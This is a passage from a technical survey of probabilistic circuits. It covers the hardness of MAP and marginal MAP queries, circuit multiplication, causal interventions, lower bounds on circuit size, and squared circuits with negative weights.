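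Approximation is also hard. For a mixture like this, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor much smaller than the number of components, unless P = NP. The guarantees get far worse with one more layer of nodes. But these are worst cases, and the exact solver in *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Mei, Jiang and Tu, 2017) ran reasonably fast on circuits with up to 1,000 variables and 150,000 edges.

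Another option is to change the query by including the hidden variable of each sum node in the assignment. Each hidden variable's value selects one child of its sum node, which makes the circuit deterministic. For the hidden Markov model of wet and dry spells, this gives the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable combination of weather and hidden spells. The weather in that combination may differ from the most probable weather after summing over the spells.

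### Marginal MAP

A marginal MAP query finds the most probable values of some variables while summing out others. In the wet lawn example, the most probable complete explanation was rain with the sprinkler off. If we ask only about rain and sum over the sprinkler, no rain is more probable than rain (0.21 versus 0.19). We can answer a query about one yes-or-no variable by comparing two marginals, but 50 such variables have about 10^15 possible combinations.

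Determinism is not enough to make marginal MAP tractable, because summing out a variable can destroy determinism. In the deterministic traffic circuit, the root's two children have disjoint supports only because of the weather variable. Once we sum out the weather, both children give a jam a positive probability. Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations*, note that marginal MAP remains NP-hard even on circuits that make both marginals and MAP tractable.

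Q-determinism makes marginal MAP tractable for one set of query variables, Q. We take maxima at the sum nodes that cover variables in Q and ordinary sums at the other sum nodes. A different Q generally needs a different circuit, which Choi and colleagues consider infeasible for a model that has to answer varied questions.

The paper's own solver prunes the circuit for each query. For every edge, it computes an upper bound on the probability of any assignment that uses the edge. If a known assignment has a higher probability than this bound, the solver can delete the edge without changing the answer. In the paper's example, the two branches at the root have bounds of 0.558 and 0.336, so finding any assignment with a probability above 0.336 is enough to remove the second branch. Repeated pruning leaves a circuit from which the answer can be read directly. The solver handled more benchmark problems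 than earlier solvers did, and was faster, but its worst case is still exponential.

Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, call determinism "highly restrictive" and give up certainty instead. Their method draws candidates from the circuit's conditional distribution, computes the exact probability of each, and keeps the best. If the best so far has probability p̂, the method can stop after

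(1 − ε) · ln(1/δ) / p̂

draws. The result is then within a factor 1 − ε of the maximum, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 27 draws if p̂ is 0.1 and about 2.7 million if it is one in a million. The method is therefore practical only when the best assignment has a fairly high probability, and with many query variables every single assignment may be very improbable. It is also a search, though one that programmers wrote and can inspect.

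### Multiplying two circuits

Many other queries combine two functions. The expectation of a function f under a model p is Σ_x p(x) · f(x), so if f is also a circuit, we can multiply the two circuits and sum the result over x. For this sum to be easy, the product must be a smooth and decomposable circuit.

Suppose p and q are models of rain, jams and accidents. If both separate rain from the other two variables, their product separates as well:

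[p₁(rain) · p₂(jam, accident)] · [q₁(rain) · q₂(jam, accident)] = [p₁q₁](rain) · [p₂q₂](jam, accident).

The same method then multiplies the smaller pieces. But if q groups rain with jams and leaves accidents separate, the product contains p₂(jam, accident) and q₁(rain, jam). The jam variable connects the other two, so the product no longer splits. The two circuits therefore need a shared vtree, or at least compatible splits. Vergari and colleagues prove that multiplication is otherwise #P-hard, even if each circuit is deterministic and follows its own vtree.

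At sum nodes, the product contains every pair of children:

(Σ_i w_i p_i) · (Σ_j v_j q_j) = Σ_i Σ_j w_i v_j · p_i q_j.

Multiplying two nodes with 100 children each produces a node with 10,000 children, so the resulting circuit can be as large as the product of the two original sizes. Multiplying two circuits of a million edges could give 10^12 edges, and a chain of such products grows exponentially with its length. Determinism can make the result much smaller, because many pairs of children are never non-zero together and can be dropped. A deterministic circuit can be multiplied by itself in linear time, since each child overlaps only with itself.

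Two circuits with different vtrees can sometimes be multiplied after one is restructured. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for converting a circuit to a new vtree and derives polynomial-time multiplication for some new cases. It suggests that a model could be trained with a less restrictive structure and restructured when a query requires it.

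Multiplication also gives the probability of a logical constraint. In the hidden Markov model, for example, a circuit can represent the constraint that it rains on exactly two of the three days. It goes through the days in order, counts the rainy ones, and outputs 1 if the final count is two and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it by the model gives a circuit with one node for each combination of day, hidden spell and count. The total of this new circuit is 0.284, the probability of exactly two rainy days. Over 100 days, about 10^29 weather sequences have exactly 50 rainy days, but the product needs at most 202 combinations of spell and count per day.

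The constraint's circuit must be deterministic, so that each permitted sequence counts once. A circuit for "rain on day 1 or rain on day 2" that added the two conditions would double-count sequences with rain on both days.

Some expectations need no vtree. For example, the expected number of rainy days is the sum of 100 marginal probabilities. Vergari and colleagues show that means and variances are tractable for any smooth and decomposable circuit whose leaves are simple enough.

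### The compositional atlases

Researchers used to work out a separate algorithm and hardness proof for each new query. Vergari and colleagues instead split queries into basic operations: sums, products, powers, quotients, logarithms and exponentials. For each operation, their atlas lists the properties the inputs must have, the properties of the output, and the running time. To analyse a complex query, we check that each step's output meets the requirements of the next.

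The Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, for example, is Σ_x p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)]. We compute the quotient p/q, take its logarithm, multiply by p and sum over x. The final sum needs a decomposable circuit, which the multiplication can produce if p and q are compatible. The logarithm needs determinism, because the logarithm of a sum does not simplify when several terms are non-zero. At a deterministic sum node only one child is non-zero, so log Σ_c w_c N_c(x) is log w_c + log N_c(x) for that child.

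Vergari and colleagues tested the approach on circuits learned from benchmark data. Computing the divergence took 0.3 to 4 seconds on six datasets. On a seventh, of DNA sequences, it took 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than three million edges. A specialised program was faster on the smaller circuits but took 220 seconds on the DNA data. The products were far smaller than the theoretical limit because the circuits were deterministic.

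Computing the exponential of a circuit is hard even when the circuit is deterministic, because the exponential of a product is neither a sum nor a product of exponentials. Other functions are unlikely to be tractable, because powers, logarithms and exponentials are the only non-linear continuous functions that turn a sum or product of inputs into a sum or product of outputs.

The 2021 atlas leaves out maximization. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Mauá and colleagues, 2024) includes it by letting the meaning of addition vary. A circuit can use ordinary sums to compute probabilities, maxima to find the best assignment, or logical "or" to check whether an assignment is possible. The queries can then be built from three operations: combining over the values of some variables, multiplying two circuits, and applying a function to a circuit's output. Marginal MAP, for instance,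 sums over the hidden variables, switches from sums to maxima, and maximizes over the rest.

Wang and colleagues prove that a certain ordering of the variables leaves the general two-stage problem #P-hard. An earlier paper had claimed that this ordering, together with determinism, made a whole family of such queries tractable, but they give a two-variable example in which its algorithm returns 1 instead of the correct answer, 2. The algorithm fails at the switch between stages, again because summing out the inner variables can destroy determinism.

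### The effects of interventions

A circuit fitted to observations represents how often things occur together, which does not determine what would happen if someone intervened. In the traffic circuit, seeing a jam raises the probability of rain from 0.41 to 0.573. If rain causes jams, creating a jam by closing a lane leaves the probability of rain at 0.41. If jams caused rain, creating one would raise it to 0.573. Both causal directions fit the same joint distribution, so no computation on the circuit can show which is correct.

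We have to add a causal diagram, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The diagram comes from experiments or from knowledge of the subject. Sometimes it lets us calculate the effect of an intervention from observed probabilities alone. A common case uses a set of variables Z that accounts for all the common causes of the action X and the outcome Y, and that X does not itself affect. The backdoor formula is then

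P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(y | x, z),

where do(x) means that someone sets X to x. An ordinary conditional probability would weight the cases by P(z | x) instead of P(z).

This difference matters for a system that has to judge whether a software patch is safe. In an invented example, a server is unstable 20% of the time, and operators apply the patch 90% of the time when the server is unstable but only 10% of the time when it is stable. The patch lowers the probability of an outage from 0.50 to 0.40 on an unstable server and from 0.05 to 0.04 on a stable one.

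| | With patch | Without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability of an outage | 0.289 | 0.062 |
| Probability of an outage after intervention | 0.112 | 0.140 |

The conditional probabilities make the patch look very dangerous because operators mostly apply it to servers already in trouble. Correcting for this with the backdoor formula shows that the patch helps.

The formula is easy to compute when Z has only one variable, but the sum can be hard when Z has many. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that computing it is #P-hard even if the circuit is deterministic and follows a vtree. The sum is hard because P(y | x, z) requires dividing by P(x, z), and summing out Y to get P(x, z) can destroy the determinism that division needs. They avoid this by requiring determinism for X and Z together, which makes the computation time quadratic in circuit size. Wang and colleagues later reduced this to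 linear time for circuits that are also deterministic for Z alone, and these circuits do not need a vtree.

Wang and Kwiatkowska compared their method with simple counting on data drawn from five known causal networks, with 1,000 data points each. Counting was much more accurate with four adjustment variables. On one network, its error was 0.014, against 0.269 for the circuit. The circuit did better with 13 or more variables, and with 59 its error was 0.004, against 0.051 for counting. Both methods use the correct adjustment set, and the circuit evaluates the formula exactly, so the circuit's errors come from the distribution it learned.

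If the full causal diagram and its probabilities are known, a program can compile them into a circuit, as it can any other Bayesian network. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) explains that such a circuit also answers interventional queries in time linear in the circuit's size, though that size can be exponential in the worst case.

### What a question-answering system would need

Many scientific questions are conditional queries, such as the probability that a patient has pneumonia given a cough and an X-ray, or the probability of rain in Montreal on a given date. Comparing two named hypotheses takes only two conditional probabilities. A claim that combines several facts, such as "at least three of these ten sites are contaminated", is a logical constraint, and computing its probability may require a product of circuits.

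Finding the best hypothesis is harder if nobody has listed the candidates. "Which combination of diseases best explains these symptoms?" is a marginal MAP query, because we have to sum over the many details of the patient's body that the question leaves out. Finding the molecular structure that best fits a measured spectrum has the same form. Choosing the best plan also combines a maximization with an expectation.

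Planning an experiment can lead to nested expectations. To find how much a set of tests Y would tell us about a set of diseases X, we average the change in our beliefs over all possible results. This is the mutual information,

Σ_x,y P(x, y) · log[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))].

A query about one disease and one test needs only a handful of marginals, but queries over large sets of variables are hard in general. Wang and Kwiatkowska's method would require a circuit that is deterministic for X and for Y separately, and they show that such a circuit must rule out some combinations of values, which would be undesirable in a medical model. The Scientist AI also takes an expectation over theories. If the theories correspond to different settings of a circuit's weights, evaluating a single circuit does not compute that expectation.

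A system can avoid the hard query of finding the single most probable explanation by averaging over several. In LawZero's design, the Explainer proposes these explanations and the Predictor averages over them. A circuit could sample them exactly from its conditional distribution, without any maximization, by choosing one child at random at each sum node according to the updated weights.

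## What small circuits cannot represent

The running times above are all relative to circuit size. Computing marginals in linear time is of little use if the circuit has 10^30 edges, and some simple distributions do need circuits that large.

### Expressive efficiency

A large enough circuit can represent any distribution over n yes-or-no variables. Its root can be a sum node with one child for each of the 2^n complete assignments, weighted by that assignment's probability, which is the full probability table in another form. The expressive efficiency of a class of circuits describes which distributions the class can represent with circuits whose size grows only polynomially with n. *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic Circuits and Determinantal Point Processes* (Zhang, Holtzen and Van den Broeck, 2020) also calls this succinctness. One class is at least as succinct as another if, for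 every circuit in the other class, it contains an equivalent circuit that is at most polynomially larger.

Almost all distributions lack a small circuit. Specifying an arbitrary distribution over 100 yes-or-no variables takes 2^100 − 1 numbers, but a circuit with a million edges has at most a few million adjustable numbers. Neural networks of practical size have the same limitation. The informative results are therefore about distributions with a short description, especially those that some other method handles easily.

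### Two equal strings

Suppose a computer writes n random bits x₁, …, x_n and stores a perfect copy y₁, …, y_n. Each of the 2^n pairs of equal strings has probability 2^(−n), and every other pair has probability zero.

A vtree that groups each bit with its copy gives a small circuit:

P(x, y) = Π_i (½ · [x_i = 1] · [y_i = 1] + ½ · [x_i = 0] · [y_i = 0]),

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each factor is a sum node over two product nodes with two leaves each. Counting the edge from the root, that makes seven edges per bit, so the circuit has 7n edges.

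Now suppose the vtree first separates all of x from all of y. Every product node that covers all the variables then multiplies a function of x by a function of y, and the root adds up N such products:

P(x, y) = Σ_k f_k(x) · g_k(y), with k running from 1 to N.

To find the smallest possible N, we write the probabilities as a matrix with a row for each value of x and a column for each value of y. For n = 2 the matrix is:

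| | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 01 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x = 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A product f(x) · g(y) gives a matrix of rank 1, because every row is a multiple of g. A sum of N such matrices has rank at most N. But the matrix for equal strings has rank 2^n, because each row has its only non-zero entry in a different column. So N must be at least 2^n.

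| Bits per string | Edges, matching bits grouped | Product terms, strings separated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | at least 4 |
| 10 | 70 | at least 1,024 |
| 20 | 140 | at least 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 350 | at least 1.1 × 10^15 |

A more direct argument works when the weights are non-negative. If one term is positive for both (00, 00) and (11, 11), then f(00) and g(11) are both positive. The term is then also positive for (00, 11), which should have probability zero, and no other term can cancel it by subtraction. Each term can therefore be positive for only one pair. The rank argument is more general because it also holds when weights can be negative.

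A split of the variables that separates k of the n matching pairs needs 2^k terms. Pairs that stay together don't increase this number. A hidden Markov model that emits all of x before any of y therefore needs 2^n hidden states, because its state must store the whole string x before it starts emitting y. If it emits x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, its state only needs to store one bit of x at a time.

For any distribution, a split with N terms and non-negative weights can represent at most log₂ N bits of mutual information between its two sides. The N terms amount to a hidden variable with N values, and the two sides are independent once we know its value. A circuit with a million terms at its top split can therefore represent at most about 20 bits of mutual information between the two sides.

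### Distributions that are hard for every vtree

Choosing a better vtree solves the problem for equal strings, but not in general. *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) constructs functions that need an exponentially large circuit for every vtree.

A known result is that any smooth and decomposable circuit of size s whose internal nodes have two children each equals a sum of at most s products. Each product divides the variables into two groups, each containing between a third and two thirds of the variables. If the circuit follows a vtree, all the products use the same two groups, and the rank of the matrix for that division is a lower bound on the circuit's size.

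The functions come from graphs. Each node i of the graph has a yes-or-no variable x_i, and

F(x) = Π (1 + max(x_i, x_j)),

where the product runs over all links (i, j). Each link doubles the score if at least one of its ends is 1. Dividing by the total score gives a probability distribution. If a single link joins the two groups, the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. If k separate links join the groups, with no other links among their ends, the rank is at least 2^k.

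De Colnet and Mengel choose an expander as the graph, in which every node has three links and every group of up to half the nodes has many neighbours outside it. The number of separate links between two groups of comparable size grows in proportion to n, however we divide the graph into them. The circuit's size is therefore exponential in n for every vtree. An arithmetic circuit without structural restrictions computes F in a number of steps polynomial in n, but it cannot compute marginals in one pass.

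This distribution is a graphical model in which each variable interacts directly with only three others. Simple local rules therefore do not guarantee a small structured circuit.

### Spanning trees

A circuit without a fixed vtree can divide its variables differently in different branches, so a matrix for one division no longer gives a bound on the circuit's size. In *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, Martens and Medabalimi found a distribution that no small circuit can represent if it is smooth and decomposable, even though other methods can easily compute the distribution's marginals.

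A set of m towns has n = m(m − 1)/2 possible roads, one between each pair, and each road has a yes-or-no variable. A spanning tree is a set of roads that connects all the towns without forming a loop. The distribution gives every spanning tree the same probability and every other set of roads probability zero. With 20 towns there are 190 possible roads and 20^18 spanning trees, or about 2.6 × 10^23.

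Kirchhoff's matrix tree theorem turns counting these trees into computing a determinant. We write a matrix with a row and a column for each town, the number of roads at each town on the diagonal, and −1 wherever a road joins two towns. We then delete one town's row and column. For four towns this leaves

| | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Town 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
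| Town 4 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The determinant is 16, the number of spanning trees. Removing the road between towns 2 and 3 lowers their diagonal entries to 2, changes the entries that link them to 0, and reduces the determinant to 8, so half of the trees include the road. Martens and Medabalimi extend this method to compute any marginal in time proportional to about n^1.19.

Their proof that no small circuit exists has five steps:

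1. A smooth and decomposable circuit of size s equals a sum of at most s² products g · h. The factor g depends on one group of roads and h on the rest, and each group contains between a third and two thirds of the roads.
2. None of the products is ever negative, so each must be zero for every set of roads that is not a spanning tree.
3. Consider three towns for which g depends on two of the connecting roads and h on the third. If g can be positive with its two roads present, and h can be positive with its road present, then the product is positive for some set of roads that contains a loop. To avoid this, the product must be zero whenever the first two roads are present, or zero whenever the third one is.
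4. There are at least m³/60 such triangles, and each adds a constraint. A random spanning tree almost always violates one of them, so each product is positive for at most a fraction 2^(−m/15120) of the trees.
5. The products must cover every tree between them, so there are at least 2^(m/15120) products, and s is at least 2^(m/30240).

This proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. It also rules out small circuits that approximate the distribution arbitrarily closely. But the constant in the exponent is so small that the bound doesn't rule out any circuit of practical size. The bound reaches only 2 at 30,240 towns, or about 457 million variables. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would improve the constant substantially.

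Poon and Domingos noticed that almost every known model with tractable marginals could be written as a sum-product network, and speculated that this might be true of all distributions with tractable marginals. The distribution over spanning trees is a counterexample. A neural network of modest size can check whether a set of roads is a spanning tree. Some deep probabilistic models, such as deep Boltzmann machines, can represent the distribution compactly, but they have no general method for computing marginals.

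Determinants also define a family of distributions called determinantal point processes, or DPPs. A DPP selects a set of items with probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix that records how similar they are. If two items have a similarity of 0.9 and the matrix has 1s on its diagonal, the determinant for the pair is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The determinant for each item alone, and for the empty set, is 1, so the DPP selects both items with probability 0.19 / 3.19, or about 0.06. Engineers use DPPs to choose varied sentences for a summary or varied products for a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues prove that some DPPs have no compact representation in certain classes of circuits, and note that a circuit for determinants needs at least one negative weight.

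### What each restriction costs

De Colnet and Mengel study eight classes of circuits with non-negative constants and work out how much larger each structural property can make a circuit. They replace every sum with a logical "or", every product with "and", and every positive constant with 1. Because non-negative numbers cannot cancel, the resulting logical circuit outputs 1 exactly for the assignments with positive probability, and it is the same size as the original. Lower bounds others had proved for logical circuits therefore also apply to probabilistic ones.

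| Change to a circuit | Worst-case increase in size |
|---|---|
| Make a decomposable circuit smooth | polynomial |
| Make a smooth and consistent circuit decomposable | polynomial |
| Make a consistent circuit smooth | exponential |
| Make a decomposable circuit deterministic | exponential |

The extra size that determinism can require matters most here, because determinism makes MAP queries tractable. The standard example, from work by Martin Sauerhoff, is a function on an n × n grid of bits. A grid passes the row test if an odd number of its rows have a sum divisible by 3, and the column test applies the same rule to columns. The function is 1 if the grid passes at least one of the tests.

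A decomposable circuit can handle the two tests in separate branches. One branch goes through the grid row by row, tracking the current row's remainder and whether the count so far is odd. The other does the same column by column, and a sum node joins them. This circuit's size is proportional to n², but it is not deterministic, because a grid that passes both tests makes both branches non-zero. A deterministic circuit has to separate out the grids that pass both tests, and its size is at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c, written 2^Ω(n).

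Depth and the reuse of nodes also affect how large a circuit must be. Martens and Medabalimi show that each additional layer lets small circuits represent more distributions, although the benefit shrinks greatly beyond a depth of about (log n)². They also show that tree-shaped circuits, in which every node has only one parent, can be less efficient than circuits that reuse nodes. An early learning algorithm by Gens and Domingos produces only tree-shaped circuits.

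### Allowing some error

Most applications do not need an exact copy of a distribution. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, ask whether accepting a small error avoids the need for exponentially large circuits. They measure error mainly by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

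Their argument uses the satisfiability problem, SAT, which asks whether any assignment makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would imply P = NP. Given a formula f over variables X₁, …, X_n, they add a variable Y and build

f′ = (Y ∧ f) ∨ (¬Y ∧ X₁ ∧ … ∧ X_n).

Let P be the uniform distribution over the assignments that satisfy f′. The second half of f′ always contributes exactly one assignment, so P exists even if f has no solutions. If f has M solutions, then

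P(Y = 1) = M / (M + 1).

P(Y = 1) is 0 if f has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. For example, (X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ ¬X₁ has one solution, which gives exactly 1/2. Suppose we can quickly build a model Q that has tractable marginals and a total variation distance from P of less than 1/4. Q(Y = 1) is then below 1/4 if f has no solution and above 1/4 if it has one, so a single marginal query on Q solves SAT.

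The result applies to every kind of model with tractable marginals, and it extends to other measures of error. For instance, a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 1/8 (with natural logarithms) guarantees a total variation distance below 1/4.

The proof shows that finding Q is hard, not that no small Q exists. If f has exactly one solution, then P is uniform over two assignments, and a circuit with 2n + 4 edges represents it exactly. The hard part is finding the solution, which one branch of the circuit has to encode. Leland and Choi nevertheless conclude that polynomial-size smooth and decomposable circuits cannot approximate all distributions unless P = NP. The reduction alone does not establish this, since every formula might have a small Q that no fast procedure finds.

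This kind of hardness affects anyone compiling a theory, written as a set of rules, into a circuit. The finished circuit might be small and answer every query quickly, but building it could still require solving a hard search problem.

Even a good approximation can give bad answers to conditional queries. Leland and Choi show that if the total variation distance between an approximation and the true distribution is below ε, every marginal is within ε of its true value, and so is the probability of the best assignment in a MAP query. Conditional probabilities have no such guarantee, because they divide by the probability of the evidence, which can be small. Suppose an alarm sounds on 1% of days. Under the true distribution P, there is a fault on 90% of those days, but under the approximation Q, there is a fault on only 10% of them. P and Q agree about everything else. The total variation distance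 is only 0.008, but anyone who used Q to interpret the alarm would greatly underestimate the chance of a fault. World models receive many queries about unusual situations, where a small overall error guarantees the least about the accuracy of the answer.

Leland and Choi also present a theorem that a distribution based on the grid tests, with n² variables, has a decomposable circuit of size proportional to n², but that any deterministic and decomposable circuit within a total variation distance of about 1/16 of that distribution has size 2^Ω(n). The proof starts with a deterministic circuit that approximates the distribution and removes the assignments with very low probability. What remains can be treated as a logical circuit that approximates the grid tests, so Sauerhoff's lower bound applies.

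The published proof appears to have two gaps. It removes each edge whose most probable assignment falls below a threshold, in order to delete improbable assignments, but an improbable assignment may use only edges that more probable ones also use. For example, with three independent variables that are each true with probability 0.9, the threshold is 1/16. The assignment with all three false has probability 0.001, but each edge it uses also belongs to an assignment with probability 0.081, so the procedure deletes nothing. The proof also treats the target distribution as almost uniform over the grids that pass, although its circuit gives double weight to grids that pass both tests. The theorem may still be true, and the result that determinism can require exponentially larger circuits for exact representation does not depend on either step.

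### Easy marginals without a small circuit

Decomposable circuits with non-negative weights cannot represent spanning trees compactly, but more general circuits that allow subtraction can, by computing determinants. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal et al., 2025) shows that some functions with easy marginals have no small circuit of any kind, assuming that FP ≠ #P. This assumption means that no polynomial-time method can count the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and it follows from P ≠ NP.

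The class includes every circuit that computes a polynomial in which no variable has a power above one, as long as the intermediate results have moderate degree and a fast program can write out the circuit for each n. This covers smooth and decomposable circuits, determinantal point processes (DPPs) and the other known models with tractable marginals.

Their counterexample is a system of parity equations. It has variables x_i, y_ijk and z_ijk, where i, j and k each run from 1 to n. The function is 1 if, for all i, j and k,

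y_ijk ⊕ x_i ⊕ x_j ⊕ x_k = 1 and y_ijk ⊕ z_ijk = 1,

and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊕ stands for addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Its marginals are easy, because fixing some variables leaves a system of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination can solve. If the system has v free variables, r independent equations and no contradiction, it has 2^(v − r) solutions.

To prove that this function has no small circuit, Broadrick and colleagues use a different query, the total over all assignments with exactly k ones. All the circuits they consider make this query easy. In the traffic circuit, for example, we can set the indicators for rain and for a jam to a symbol t and the other two to 1, which gives

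f = 0.398 + 0.344t + 0.258t².

The coefficient of t, 0.344, is the probability that exactly one of rain and a jam occurs. This method works for any number of variables and does not require a vtree.

For the parity function, however, the same query is #P-hard. Fixing y_ijk = 0 and z_ijk = 1 imposes the equation x_i ⊕ x_j ⊕ x_k = 1. If we leave both free, the x variables are unconstrained, because y_ijk can take whichever value satisfies the equation. In every solution exactly one of y_ijk and z_ijk is 1, so the y and z variables always contribute n³ ones. We can therefore count the solutions with k ones of any system of three-variable parity equations by fixing the corresponding y and z variables and counting the full function's solutions with k + n³ ones. That counting problem is known to be #P-complete, and a small circuit would solve it in polynomial time.

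The theorem excludes only small circuits that a fast program can write out. The SAT reduction has the same limitation, but it matters much more there because every formula needs its own circuit. Here a single circuit for each n would handle every system of equations over n variables. Even if nobody could find that circuit, its existence would mean that #P counting is easy given the circuit, which complexity theorists also consider very unlikely.

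A more compact family of tractable models may therefore exist, but it would probably support fewer queries. Circuits can also handle virtual evidence, which makes some values more or less likely without ruling any out. Suppose an unreliable sensor reports a jam 90% of the time when there is one and 20% when the road is clear. If it reports a jam, setting the indicators for jam and clear to 0.9 and 0.2 raises the probability of rain from 0.41 to 0.51. A certain jam would raise it to 0.573. Broadrick and colleagues prove that, on an idealized computer with exact real-number arithmetic, every function that allows fast queries of this kind has a small circuit. Whether this is also true on ordinary computers is an open question.

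### Worst cases and natural distributions

Mathematicians chose the functions in all of these lower bounds because they could prove something about them. The bounds show that some distributions with short descriptions have no small circuit, but they do not imply that distributions over weather, diseases or language need large ones. Martens and Medabalimi leave open whether most natural distributions are fundamentally different from those over spanning trees. They also acknowledge that a distribution with intractable marginals may be impossible for any model to learn in practice, in which case little is lost if small circuits cannot represent it.

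The limit on shared information is easier to apply to real data. If we can keep dividing a system into parts that share only a few bits, a small circuit may be able to represent it. An HMM does well when the recent past contains most of what matters for the future. But real data also contain copies, such as an invoice that gives a random 12-digit order number at the top and repeats it at the bottom. Any circuit whose vtree separates the two mentions needs at least 10^12 terms at that split to represent all the possible numbers exactly. The second mention appears in a different place in each document, so no vtree can pair the matching digits in advance. A 2026 comparison of circuits with Transformers, the networks behind current language models, gives some evidence of how much copying limits circuits on real text.

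Encryption is a real-world example of this limit. A cipher is a short program that turns a message and a secret key into scrambled text. Suppose a small circuit represented the joint distribution of 128-bit keys, messages and scrambled texts. Given a long enough message and its scrambled version, we could recover the key with at most 128 conditional queries, each taking two passes through the circuit. If the cipher is secure, nobody can build such a circuit. Other models could not recover the key either, but they could store the cipher's rules compactly and use them to predict the scrambled text from the message and key.

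The same trade-off affects the Scientist AI, whose 2025 design can keep its world model short because the inference machine answers the queries. A circuit must be large enough to answer every marginal and conditional query by itself. If a rule is easy to apply forward but hard to reverse, a small circuit cannot represent it exactly.

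## Extensions that represent more and keep exact marginals

The circuits described so far have non-negative weights that stay the same for every query, and hidden variables with finitely many values. Relaxing these restrictions lets a small circuit represent more distributions while keeping marginals computable in polynomial time, at least for the variables inside the circuit. Each change requires more computation or loses a guarantee.

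| Extension | What changes | Time for a marginal | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared circuit | weights can be negative, and the output is squared | up to the square of circuit size | nodes are no longer probabilities |
| Generating circuit | the circuit computes a polynomial whose coefficients are the probabilities | circuit size times number of variables | nothing keeps the probabilities non-negative |
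| Integral circuit | hidden variables are continuous | linear in the size of the discretized circuit | answers only approximate the original model |
| Conditional circuit | a neural network sets the weights from an input | one run of the network, then linear | no exact answers about the input |

### Subtraction and squaring

An ordinary sum node can add probability but not subtract it, so it can need many components to represent a density with a hole, an improbable region surrounded by probable ones. *Subtractive Mixture Models via Squaring* (Loconte, Sladek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ring in two dimensions. A mixture that only adds Gaussians needs many small ones placed around the ring, but two are enough if the model can subtract a narrow Gaussian from a wide one.

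A one-dimensional version subtracts a narrow bell curve from a wide one and squares the result:

c(x) = e^(−x²/8) − e^(−x²/2), p(x) = c(x)² / Z.

| x | Wide curve | Narrow curve | c(x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.276 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.471 | 0.266 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.011 | 0.314 | 0.118 |

The density is zero at the centre and peaks near −1.9 and 1.9. An ordinary mixture of two components would fit it almost as well, because a hole on a line has only two sides. Subtraction saves more components in higher dimensions, where an ordinary mixture has to surround the hole with them.

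Squaring keeps the density non-negative whatever the weights are. Without it, only some weights work. Twice the wide Gaussian density minus the narrow one is valid, just reaching zero at the centre, but three times the wide density minus twice the narrow one is about −0.2 there, so it is not a valid density. Statisticians have worked out which weights are safe for a few simple families, such as Gaussians, but other families would need their own rules, and a usable rule may not exist.

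An exponential would also keep the density positive, but the constant Z, which makes the total probability 1, would then usually be intractable. The square of a sum expands into finitely many products:

Z = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ∫ c_i(x) c_j(x) dx.

In the example, Z = 3.545 − 2 × 2.242 + 1.772 = 0.833. A mixture of K components needs K(K + 1)/2 such integrals, or 500,500 for 1,000 components. Each is easy to compute for common families. For example, the product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian up to a constant.

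We can square a deep circuit efficiently if it follows a vtree. Computing a marginal can then take time proportional to the square of the circuit's size. Loconte and colleagues give a tighter bound of L · M² for a circuit with L layers that each take time at most M. Computing the density of a complete assignment is faster, because we can evaluate the original circuit once and square its output. Training therefore needs the full squared circuit only once per batch, to compute Z.

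*How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* (2023) applies squaring to knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (aspirin, treats, headache). Existing models give each triple a score that can be negative. Squaring the scores gives a joint distribution over triples. A graph with a million entities and a thousand relations has 10^15 possible triples, but the time to sum over them exactly grows only as (entities + relations) × (circuit size)².

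Subtraction makes the circuit harder to interpret, because a node's output can be negative and we can no longer read a sum node as a hidden variable whose weights are prior probabilities. We also have to sample the variables one at a time from their exact conditional distributions, rather than by picking one child at each sum node. Rounding errors matter more too, because large terms can nearly cancel, as they do in the calculation of Z above.

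Subtraction also does not combine well with determinism, the usual way of making MAP queries easy. Loconte and colleagues prove that squaring a deterministic circuit gives a circuit of the same size with non-negative weights, because each assignment uses only one child of each sum node and leaves nothing to subtract.

### What squaring can and cannot represent

Loconte and colleagues show that some squared circuits are exponentially smaller than any equivalent ordinary circuit with a vtree. Their function uses a graph with a yes-or-no variable X_u for each node u:

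F(X) = (1 − Σ X_u X_v)²,

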